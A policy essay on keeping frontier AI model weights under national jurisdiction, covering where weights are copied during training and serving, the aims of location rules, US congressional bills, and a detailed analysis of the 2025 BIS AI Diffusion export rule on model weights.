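# Keeping frontier AI model weights under national jurisdiction: where models are trained, where copies are held and whose law applies

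## What are model weights, and where do they go between training and use?

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during training. Together with a small amount of code, they make up the working model, so anyone who has a copy and the machines to run it has nearly everything the training produced. Some governments and policy writers therefore want the weights of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to stay under national jurisdiction, where the home country can make and enforce rules about them. Such a demand can concern where a company trains its model, where it keeps copies, or who it allows to access them, and a rule written for one of these may not affect the others.

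### What the file contains

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. A weight is the strength of the connection between two units. Engineers set the weights by training the network, not by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written for governments, training software feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve the output where it is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, these adjustments add up to an ability to translate Chinese or write software. The file that stores the weights contains only tables of numbers, with no written rules of grammar.

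Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published for download in July 2026, gives an idea of how large model weights can be. Moonshot AI's documentation page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the weights and the few other learned numbers that go with them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. This is about the expected size, since 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits each would take 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot stores most of the weights at four bits and the rest at higher precision. The download fits on a portable drive, and copying it over a connection of ten gigabits a second, which is not unusual in a data centre, takes about twenty minutes.

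Producing the original weights is expensive. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, its flagship model of 2025, and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to about 28,000 years on a single chip. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing such models to hardware and 29 to 49 per cent to research staff, with energy making up a small remainder. It projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. These sums leave out much of the spending on earlier experiments, which also contribute to the finished weights. At three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a minority of spending on computing for research and development.

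In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND argued for guarding weights because anyone who obtains them can use a frontier model without having to assemble the data, chips and algorithmic improvements all over again. The only other things they need are the architecture and enough computing power for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.

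The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and which tables of numbers are multiplied together. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and all but one divide their work among 896 "experts", sub-networks of which 16 are active for any given token. Without the architecture, the file is just a collection of numbers, though RAND points out that a thief might infer the architecture from the way the numbers are arranged. Running the model also takes an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and carries out the calculation, and chips with enough memory. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, the kind in the Dell server listed as compatible with Kimi K3, have about 2.3 terabytes of memory between them, enough for the file and the intermediate results of the calculation.

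A well-funded holder of the weights could soon get the other things needed to run the model. RAND notes that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, many inference engines are free software, and chips can be rented. Only the weights are both decisive and large enough to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind AI progress, which sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation. A developer can centralise weights on secured servers, so a government that wants to keep part of a model in the country will naturally focus on them.

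### From training run to retirement

In ordinary commercial use, however, a model's weights are held in many places. This is true of closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves (developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot with Kimi K3, publish them).

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the chips, and others rent them from a cloud operator, the company that runs the machines in a data centre. The model is too large for any one chip, so software divides it among many. During pretraining, the weights exist mainly in the memory of the running machines, in one or more data centres. The developer controls the weights, but if it rents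 the chips, the cloud operator has physical access to the hardware.

Machines fail during a run of that length, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's full weights at that moment and usually some extra data for resuming the run. A late checkpoint is already a capable model. One run can produce many checkpoints, normally stored close to the training machines, and anyone whom the developer or its cloud operator allows to read that storage can copy one.

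Later training, or post-training, teaches the raw model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. This stage needs less computing power than pretraining, so a developer can move a checkpoint to another data centre or another country and continue there. The work also branches, so several versions of the weights can exist at once, with no single file that counts as the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models, describes how the developers made the smallest one. They took a checkpoint from late in its earlier training and trained it further, alternating between mathematics and programming. From the last programming checkpoint they trained two specialist versions in parallel, one for following instructions and one for science and engineering subjects. They then merged the specialists by arithmetic on their weights and refined the result using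 several other models as teachers.

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, spreads copies of the weights less visibly. One group of machines produces the attempts while another, the trainer, updates the weights. *ModelLess* (2026), a paper on sharing chips among models, explains that the trainer produces a new version at every step and sends it directly to the inference engines, so the current weights are not kept in storage. In the system the paper proposes, a new engine starts by copying the weights from a running one, over the network if necessary, so an inspector who counted only files on disks would miss all of these copies.

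The developer evaluates the model before release, which need not require more copies of the weights. Testers who send prompts and read answers have hosted access, meaning they use the model over a network without receiving its weights. Other work requires direct access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, lists the systems that need it: those for training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), inference and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal calculations). An outside institute that wants to examine the inside of a model must therefore either receive a copy or work on the developer's machines.

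Model weights spread most widely at release, when the developer copies the chosen version to inference clusters. Every group of chips that serves the model holds a complete set in memory. A popular model runs as many copies at once, often in several countries, because nearby machines respond faster and no single site has room for all the demand. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights from thieves who get into the serving machines, says that training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control, whereas inference has to spread over rented chips, shared data centres and distant regions. The weights also stay the same through millions of requests, which gives a thief plenty of time to take them.

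Many developers sell their models through cloud operators as well as through their own service, which puts a copy in another company's hands. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how this works for Bedrock, a service that offers models from a range of developers. AWS keeps one deployment account per developer in each region where Bedrock is available. When a developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software into that account. AWS's staff own and run the account, and the developer has no access to it. The operator therefore largely has custody of this copy, meaning the practical power to run, move or delete it, regardless of who owns the model.

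Developers keep backups at all these stages, and a careful developer stores them at a different site so that they survive the loss of the first. When a developer retires a model, it stops offering the model and clears it from the inference machines to make room for a successor. It may well keep the file, though, and newer models may be built from it. A ten-year-old copy would run as well as it ever did on any machine with suitable software.

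The voluntary standard drafted by Thiergart and colleagues shows how far this is from strict custody. It would confine every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights to an enclave inside a single building, cap the rate at which data can leave, and require encrypted physical media for larger transfers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these constraints may make training across several sites infeasible. They also designed the network for development and internal use, with no outside connections, so it could not host a model that serves the public.

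### The parties

One copy of a model can involve many parties. In an invented example, an American developer trains a model in Texas and serves a bank in Brazil from a data centre in Ireland. The developer owns the model. A cloud operator runs the machines in Ireland, and a property company may own the building and the power supply. A chip supplier, most likely Nvidia, made the processors and maintains the low-level software they depend on. The bank may pass the model's answers on to its own customers.

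In this example, the United States is the home state (the developer's country) and Ireland is the host state (the country where this copy is held). A widely sold model can have a dozen host states at once. Brazil hosts no copy, but its law governs the bank. One company can also fill several roles, as Google does by developing models, running a cloud and designing chips. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that inference, unlike training, separates the parties: the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it, and neither is the user. He adds an easily overlooked party, who fine-tunes an existing model or builds it into a new product. A national rule would most naturally address the developer, but when these roles are split, the developer may be unable to carry it out on every copy.

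### Four things a rule can govern

Proposals to keep weights "at home" run together four matters that the law can treat separately.

1. Where training happens. A law could require developers to carry out their large training runs inside the country. Rules that already attach to training mostly ignore geography: the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, wherever the developer performs them.
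2. Where copies are held. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper on how states might check one another's compliance with a treaty, discusses an example. It would keep a model's weights in a small number of places, such as the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few more, because otherwise nobody could monitor all of its use.
3. Which persons may handle copies. An engineer from abroad who works in California can load, alter or copy weights that have never left the state. A location rule, on training or on storage, does not touch this, so a government that minds has to regulate people.
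4. Who may use the model remotely. The customer sends text and receives text, and at no point sees the weights. A state can restrict this too, as the United States did in June 2026, but whether hosted access counts as an export is in dispute.

A rule on where a model is trained, where copies are held or who may use it does not restrict the other two. A developer required to train in its home country could send the finished weights abroad as soon as training ended, unless a second rule prevented it. A developer required to keep every copy at home could still serve users worldwide over the network, with slightly slower replies. A ban on foreign users would not by itself prevent a cloud operator from holding copies in twenty countries.

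### How an export licence works

The most readily available legal tool in the United States is the export licence, a government permission for a particular transfer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a long list of controlled goods, software and technology, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). That number, together with the destination, the recipient and the intended use, determines whether a company needs a licence. If it does, it may not proceed until BIS approves its application. When someone inside the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations also treat that as a "deemed export" to the person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreign employee the weights themselves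 probably is such a release. A rule of January 2025 would have put the weights of certain closed-weight models on the list, but BIS rescinded it that May. BIS can also require a licence without using the list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter about a particular transaction. It sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026 about two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from all users.

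## Who wants weights kept at home, and what is the rule supposed to achieve?

Most people who want frontier weights under national control have argued about data centres, treating the weights as the most valuable thing inside them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in June 2024 in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to spend trillions of dollars within the decade on clusters, large groups of chips that work together. These clusters might train and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. There were rumours that some companies would build theirs in the Middle East.

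Aschenbrenner wanted AGI data centres to be in America "or close democratic allies". He argued that in an autocracy, spies could steal the weights more easily, and the ruler could seize the data centre and run AGI himself. Even an unspoken threat to do so, he argued, would give the ruler leverage over the United States. Foreign chip factories worried him less. He compared them to uranium deposits abroad, but compared putting an AGI data centre abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

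The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also argued in *Special Compute Zones* for building the most advanced AI data centres in America. Arnab Datta, presenting the institute's work in *Compute in America*, asked how to build five-gigawatt clusters in the United States and, separately, how to secure them. He was right to separate the questions, because building a cluster in the United States doesn't ensure that it is well guarded.

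In late 2024, researchers argued against training models abroad in comments to the news outlet Transformer for its article *Why AI companies are eyeing the Middle East*. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND expected weights to be "significantly harder" for developers to secure at foreign sites. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, said one reason is that American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

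Others would accept weights being kept within a group of countries instead of just one. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes that democracies build the infrastructure together. Under the treaty proposal described earlier, which country holds the weights matters less than whether inspectors know about every site.

Few of these proposals would compel anyone. Aschenbrenner recommends natural gas, faster permits and exemptions from environmental review, and the Carnegie paper uses a financial model to show how governments could influence where companies build. President Trump came closer to compulsion in November 2026, when he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, but the threat did not have the force of law.

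### Six aims

These proposals and the arguments around them have six aims: to prevent theft, prevent seizure by a host state, let the home state inspect or halt a model, deny rivals the model, gain bargaining power, and keep the industry at home. A location rule serves some of these aims much better than others.

A rule meant to prevent theft has to control who can get at a copy, over the network or in person, and what equipment the copy runs on. Keeping the copy at home helps control physical access. Aschenbrenner notes that a thief who can get close to the machines has an easier time with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's power use. Home police and counter-intelligence services can also vet the staff and watch the site. But a hacker who breaks in over the internet may not care which country the server is in, and a dishonest employee can work anywhere.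 *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on a possible national AI programme, warns that even a national project could have Chinese back doors deep inside its data centres if it used components from existing supply chains, and predicts that moving those supply chains to America would take years. A carelessly run server in Virginia may well be easier to steal from than a well-guarded one in Norway, so location alone is a weak defence against theft.

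A location rule protects best against seizure by a host state, because it keeps the weights out of foreign governments' physical reach. To do this, it has to cover every copy that someone could run. Most of the proposals are about training clusters, so any country where the developer later serves the model could still seize a complete copy. Encryption might make a seized copy useless, but then the protection would come partly from encryption rather than from the location rule. Aschenbrenner's exception for close allies also depends on their staying close for as long as the weights are dangerous.

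To inspect or halt a model, a government needs legal power over whoever runs it and a technical means of stopping every copy. It often has the legal power already, because a company based in the United States must obey American orders about its machines abroad. The directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to take two models offline, although no rule governed where the copies were held. A location rule makes enforcement more certain, because inspectors can enter the building with a warrant, officials can have the power cut, and no foreign court can order the operator to keep the machines running. The government would still need a working off switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain the technical capacity to cut off users or shut a system down. According to the summary in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence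 Legislative Tracker* (2026), this duty falls on the company wherever its machines are.

Keeping a model from rivals means controlling who receives it and who uses it. Pilz pointed out that a Gulf state could rent its computing power to China, or train models itself and send them there. Keeping American clusters out of the Gulf would make both harder, but a Chinese company could still rent chips in America or use an American model over the internet unless some other rule stopped it. In November 2026, the US government restricted rented computing based on who the customer is. Gulf News reported in *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas* that data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to supply large volumes of computing from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other territories under US embargoes. A location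 rule is not enough to keep models from rivals, and it is not strictly necessary if the customer rule works.

A strict location rule would deny foreign hosts leverage over the home state, but the home state would give up some of its own. If the clusters are abroad, the host gains influence over copyright, safety rules and who may use the chips, as Pilz told Transformer. The home state can also bargain by attaching conditions to machines that other countries want, but only if it is willing to export them. The United States had some success with this in 2024. Almost all AI chips come from American designers, so Washington could hold up exports, and in mid-September Microsoft was still waiting for licences to ship some components for its deal with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 said that it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress thought that such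 conditional supply could grow into a multilateral regime, which he called "chips-for-peace-style".

Keeping the industry at home means keeping construction, power plants, engineers and tax revenue, and whether a rule does this depends on what it requires to be in the country. Requiring developers to train or serve models on domestic machines would bring investment, but requiring them to keep the weights in the country would bring very little, since Kimi K3 fits on a portable drive and a developer could comply with a few racks of storage. If other rules allowed copies abroad, the developer could do all its computing abroad while the official file stayed at home. The United States starts from a strong position. According to the Carnegie paper, it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and its projects moved faster than those in most other countries.

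### Cost, markets and power

The main practical objection is that the United States may not have enough electricity. Transformer reported an Institute for Progress estimate that AI data centres worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while total American generation would probably grow by only 30. Fist, who co-wrote the estimate, thought the country could build just a few five-gigawatt data centres by then, even with government help. If so, a rule against building abroad could slow American developers down instead of bringing their projects home.

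Aschenbrenner replies that the United States has plenty of gas and that the barriers are "entirely self-made". He calculates that a 10-gigawatt cluster would take a few per cent of American gas production, and that a 100-gigawatt cluster would take about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion worth of power plants. The number of wells looks a little low. At his own figure of 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well and his most favourable conversion rate, 1,200 wells would supply about 83 gigawatts, which is close enough to support his argument that the fuel exists. But barriers that voters put up still limit what developers can build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in 2026 that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were becoming tighter constraints. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress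 passes certain safeguards. If Congress adopted both that bill and a location rule, a developer would have nowhere to put a new cluster.

TechRadar, in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, notes that confining data centres to the United States could raise prices, drive away foreign customers and clash with Europe's demand for more control over its own data. This objection is much stronger against a rule on where models are run than against one on where they are trained. A bank in Frankfurt may have to care where its data goes when it uses a model, but it has little reason to care where the model was trained. A rule that confined only training to the United States would still let American companies serve that bank from Europe, though complete copies of the weights would then be within reach of European governments. Countries that cannot get American computing may also turn to China,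 a risk that Transformer gave as a reason against simply blocking chip sales to the Gulf.

The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer, because the rule concentrates power when it works as intended. If every copy of the best models is within one government's reach, that government can inspect them, shut them down or take them over, and no copy elsewhere limits what it can do. Aschenbrenner fears AGI at the mercy of a foreign ruler, but to everyone outside America, an American president is also a foreign ruler. Some Americans may have the same fear about a president they distrust.

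Supporters can answer that somebody will have this power and that a democracy is the safest holder. The Carnegie paper adds that authoritarian regimes are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so an AI race led by them carries a greater risk of catastrophic accidents. That is a good argument for keeping frontier AI among democracies, but a much weaker one for keeping it under one government. Arguably it favours spreading copies among several, so that each has some protection against the others' mistakes. The drawback is that there would be more sites to guard and more governments that could seize a copy. This will probably outweigh the added protection for someone who worries mainly about theft, but not for someone who worries mainly about abuse of power.

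### What the bills in Congress require

No bill before Congress appears to require developers to store weights in the United States. Steptoe's tracker, last updated on 3 August 2026, lists more than thirty bills that restrict AI developers and deployers, and none of its summaries mentions this requirement. The tracker covers only a selection of bills, so an obscure one may exist. The closest listed bill, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in 2025, would forbid American developers to advance AI capabilities within China and ban exports of AI technology to China, but it would leave other countries open to them.

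Congress has repeatedly proposed a duty to secure weights, which differs from a duty to keep them in one country. A developer can meet either duty while breaking the other. The duty to secure weights requires it to stop unauthorised people from reading, copying or altering them, wherever it keeps them. If the developer must instead keep them at home, it may not send them abroad even to a trusted partner with excellent security, but it could comply by storing them on a domestic server that any competent hacker could enter.

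The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they protect nonpublic weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". An American developer that copies its weights to its own data centre in Ireland has authorised the transfer, so it would not breach this clause. If a thief copies the weights from a server in Texas, the developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. It would also have to report unauthorised access, even if no weights are taken. Large developers would have to register and give their owners, main place of business and US offices, but not the places where they train models or store weights.

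The bill does more to help the government halt a model. According to Steptoe, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order, which requires a written finding, would last 90 days. These limits partly answer the objection about concentrated power, and they do not depend on where the model is.

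An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have required developers to follow security standards for weights. Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have developed or identified the standards with the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. Owners of data centres capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the precision common in training, would have had to report each one's location. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if they were general-purpose or designed for certain dangerous subjects, and if people in the United States could use them. It could therefore have applied to models trained abroad. A new office could have prohibited the release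 of a model that failed its review, and anyone who knowingly released it despite the ban would have faced up to ten years in prison.

The *AI Sovereignty Act* (2025) comes closest to trying to keep the industry at home, and it would require the least. Eugene Vindman and James Moylan introduced it in the House in September 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 240 days to report where companies are moving AI research and development abroad, which foreign partners they work with, and how the government might discourage this. The bill would impose no new duties on developers and does not mention weights, although its definition of critical AI technologies includes "data models" for purposes such as national defence.

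Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act of July 2026 is meant to let the NSA inspect frontier models before release. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model, including its weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before releasing it. Those that didn't could be fined at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could offer advice on security threats but could not block the release or insist on changes. King & Spalding advise developers to prepare for the secure transfer of sensitive model assets. If the NSA inspects a model by taking a copy, that would add another copy to protect, though the NSA would presumably keep it secure.

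Several smaller proposals follow the same pattern. A 2025 bill, covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would make developers hand over weights on request for federal evaluation. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about unauthorised access to weights, PYMNTS reported. A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal programmes, examine the measures that protect weights.

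State legislatures and other governments have made similar choices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks for governing frontier AI, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. Every framework except Anthropic's calls for security measures. CSIS also found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the most demanding had failed. Developers already have an interest in protecting weights from theft, so a law requiring it adds little to what a careful company would do anyway. A duty to keep every copy in one country would conflict with how these companies now serve their customers, giving them good commercial reasons to fight it.

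## What did the first export rule on model weights require?

Congress has not regulated the location of model weights, but the executive branch did in early 2025. On 15 January, five days before Joe Biden left the presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Most of the framework's 41 pages deal with exports of advanced chips, but the rest created the first American export control written for AI model weights. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the public can still comment, and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

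BIS allowed some weights to leave the United States, but controlled which copies could leave, who could receive them and how the recipients had to guard them. It accepted that any copy abroad adds to the risk of theft, even with a trusted holder in an allied country. But it also thought that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that their lead in the industry could depend on it. It wanted the weights of each new generation to spread in stages, to leave time to study the risks before the most advanced ones were widespread.

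### Which weights the rule covered

The rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry centres on "parameters" for an AI model "trained utilizing 10<sup>26</sup> or more 'operations'", as quoted in a law firm's summary on JD Supra. Parameters are any values that the model learns in training. Operations include fine-tuning and other training after pretraining, but not collecting or preparing data. A developer that spent 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on pretraining and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on post-training would therefore have exceeded the threshold. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, would need three months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

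BIS used training computation as a stand-in for a model's ability, which is open to dispute, and gave two reasons for the threshold. First, the weights of smaller models were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers had similar models, so controlling those weights would achieve nothing. Second, the government's technical experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

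Two notes to the entry dealt with open-weight models. Note 1 excluded any model whose parameters the developer had published. It also excluded models made by training a published one further, if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 per cent of a figure from Note 2, whichever was higher.

Note 2 raised the threshold for closed-weight models as open ones improved. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than were needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, as measured by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, closed models trained with fewer would need no licence, even if they were above 10<sup>26</sup>, and anyone could add up to 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training to an open model without bringing it under control. BIS reasoned that nobody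 would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was free to download. Exporters could decide for themselves whether a model was exempt, using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS to decide.

Oddly, Note 2 allowed a foreign company to loosen an American control. If a Chinese developer had published the strongest open-weight model of its day, as Moonshot might have done with Kimi K3, American developers would have been free to export closed models up to the same level.

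### Licences, refusals and the exception

For the remaining weights, the rule required a licence for every destination, including Canada and Britain. The requirement covered exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between holders within a foreign country. It also covered deemed exports, though a large exemption let companies with headquarters in the United States or a listed ally give their permanent regular employees access whatever their nationality. An Indian engineer on the staff of a San Francisco developer could therefore keep working with the weights, but a visiting researcher from India might have needed a licence.

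BIS described its policy on license applications in three ways. On one page of its introduction to the rule, it promised a presumption of denial for "every license application" involving covered weights, meaning that it would refuse unless the applicant gave it a good reason not to. On the next page, it limited that presumption to destinations outside a list of allies and promised a presumption of approval for those on the list. Only the regulation itself, which the archive copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, has legal force. It applies the presumption of denial to companies rather than places, covering end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are outside the listed destinations.

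The list named the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and whose companies it thought would use advanced models in ways that served American and allied interests.

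Many of the transfers that developers make would not have needed a licence application, because of License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It let a developer send covered weights without a licence to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in a listed destination. The recipient could not be in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The facility that stored the weights also had to meet three sets of security conditions.

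### What a foreign data centre had to do

BIS took these conditions from three paragraphs of its guidelines for "validated end users", data centre operators that it approves in advance to receive large numbers of chips. The weights exception applied the conditions whether or not the operator had that status.

The first, on baseline security, required the operator to meet the controls that American agencies demand of cloud services for their most sensitive unclassified data, and to have an outside assessor certify this every year. Server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. The operator also had to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips". It is hard to see how such procedures could stop the host state's own police if they came for the chips with a court order.

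The second paragraph required the operator to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to them, and cap the rate at which data could leave. If a thief could extract the full weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to narrow it to a well-defined programming interface, such as one for inference. This test was strict, because a steady leak of about 100 kilobytes a second would extract a file the size of Kimi K3's in six months, and almost any ordinary network connection is faster.

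The third required the operator to vet everyone with unescorted access. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and look more closely at those who had worked for companies based there. It also needed a programme against insider threats.

The exception's wording applied these conditions equally in Germany and Brazil, although BIS at one point described them as a safeguard for riskier destinations. Operators had until January 2026 to meet them, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. No equivalent conditions applied to weights that stayed in the United States, because export law applies to transfers.

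### A copy goes to Dublin, then to São Paulo

Suppose an American developer has a closed-weight model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, well ahead of any model with published weights, and wants to copy the weights from Texas to a data centre near Dublin run by its Irish subsidiary. The copy would be an export under 4E091, so it needs a licence unless the exception applies. The exception does apply, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is American, Ireland is not under embargo, and the data centre meets the security conditions, so the developer can send the copy without asking BIS.

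Later it sends a copy from Dublin to São Paulo. American export law still covers the weights, so this is a reexport, and Brazil is not on the list. If the recipient is another of the developer's subsidiaries, or an American cloud operator, the exception applies as it did in Dublin and the developer needs no licence. If the recipient is a Brazilian data centre company, the exception does not apply. The developer would have to apply for a licence, and BIS would presume denial, however well the Brazilian company secured its machines. The exception would not apply even if that company received the weights at its own site in Dublin, because its headquarters would still be in Brazil.

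A developer would need a licence to send a copy to Shanghai, even to its own subsidiary. The regulation's wording set no presumption of denial for an American-owned recipient there, but BIS's introduction did, and approval seems very unlikely.

Location mattered mainly in China and the other embargoed countries, although BIS called this a strategy focused on "the physical locations of model weights". Elsewhere, most cases depended on who owned the company that received the copy. Relying on ownership makes some sense as a defence against theft by Chinese spies, because an owner that answers to an allied government is easier to hold to a security standard. It does much less to prevent seizure, since the Brazilian authorities could take either company's copy in São Paulo.

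A Brazilian bank that only wanted to use the model could do so over the internet, from either site. The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access, and BIS presented such access as the way for most of the world to get the benefits. Under the guidelines for validated operators, BIS would restrict it abroad only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States.

### Models trained abroad, and foreign customers at home

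BIS also covered weights that had never been in the United States, using a foreign direct product rule. Such rules extend American export law to things made abroad with controlled American technology or equipment. They were written for factories, and the version for weights treats a data centre as one. The chips and servers are "major components" of the plant, and the weights are its product. If the plant or one of those components is subject to the EAR, so are any weights above the threshold produced there, regardless of destination.

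The chips need not be American, because an older rule already extended the EAR to advanced chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or equipment. If a French company trained a model on chips made in Taiwan with that technology, the model's weights would fall under American law. BIS argued that nobody could train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without advanced chips, that many foreign developers used chips of this kind, and that the resulting weights were as dangerous as American ones. The French company's weights would still be covered if another company fine-tuned them on unrelated chips or quantised them (stored the numbers at lower precision).

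The French developer would not necessarily need a licence. It could send a copy to its own secure site in Brazil under the same exception as an American company. But it would need a US licence to give a copy to a Brazilian customer, and the US government would probably refuse.

The reverse case is a foreign-owned company that trains in America. Suppose the Californian subsidiary of a Singaporean group rents a cluster in Texas. When training ends, the cloud operator hands over the weights. Nothing has left the country, so there may be no export, but an employee can then send the file to Singapore. BIS dealt with this by adding red flag 28 to its list of warning signs that exporters have to look into before they proceed. It applied to anyone who provided computing to help train a covered model for a company if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed destinations.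 The operator should ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, it should either apply for a licence itself or tell the customer that it has to obtain one.

Red flag 28 did not forbid the training or the handover in Texas, but an operator could be liable for aiding and abetting if the weights were later exported without a licence. An operator that asked the question and got a false answer would presumably have been better off than one that never asked, though the weights would have left the country either way. The rule for validated operators abroad was stricter. Without authorisation from BIS, they could not train a covered model outside the listed countries, or rent out computing for that purpose to a company based outside those countries. They could fine-tune one if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used for the original model.

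### Was it worth having?

When the Trump administration's Commerce Department abandoned the rule, it argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The last complaint is easy to understand, because Germany and Spain were in the first tier but Poland and Portugal, which belong to the same single market and military alliance, were not. A German bank could have received a copy of a covered model but a Polish bank could not have, though an American operator could have kept a copy in Warsaw.

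The weights provisions, though, would probably have done only modest harm to business. Developers of closed models rarely give customers a copy, and BIS described the most advanced models as closely held. The Polish bank would have used the model over the network, as it does now. The complaint about innovation applied much better to the chip provisions, which capped how much computing power many countries could receive. The weights provisions would have been most burdensome in data centres, where an operator that served models from several developers might have needed separate machines for each developer.

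The treatment of open weights is harder to defend. A developer that could not give one Brazilian company a guarded copy of a model's weights could publish the same weights for everyone, including Chinese military laboratories, without a licence. BIS said that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that for the time being the benefits of open weights to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks. It promised to keep watching. These were reasonable grounds for leaving the open models of January 2025 alone, but they do not explain why a developer should have been free to publish a model whose private export BIS considered too dangerous. BIS seems to have relied on no developer wanting to do so.

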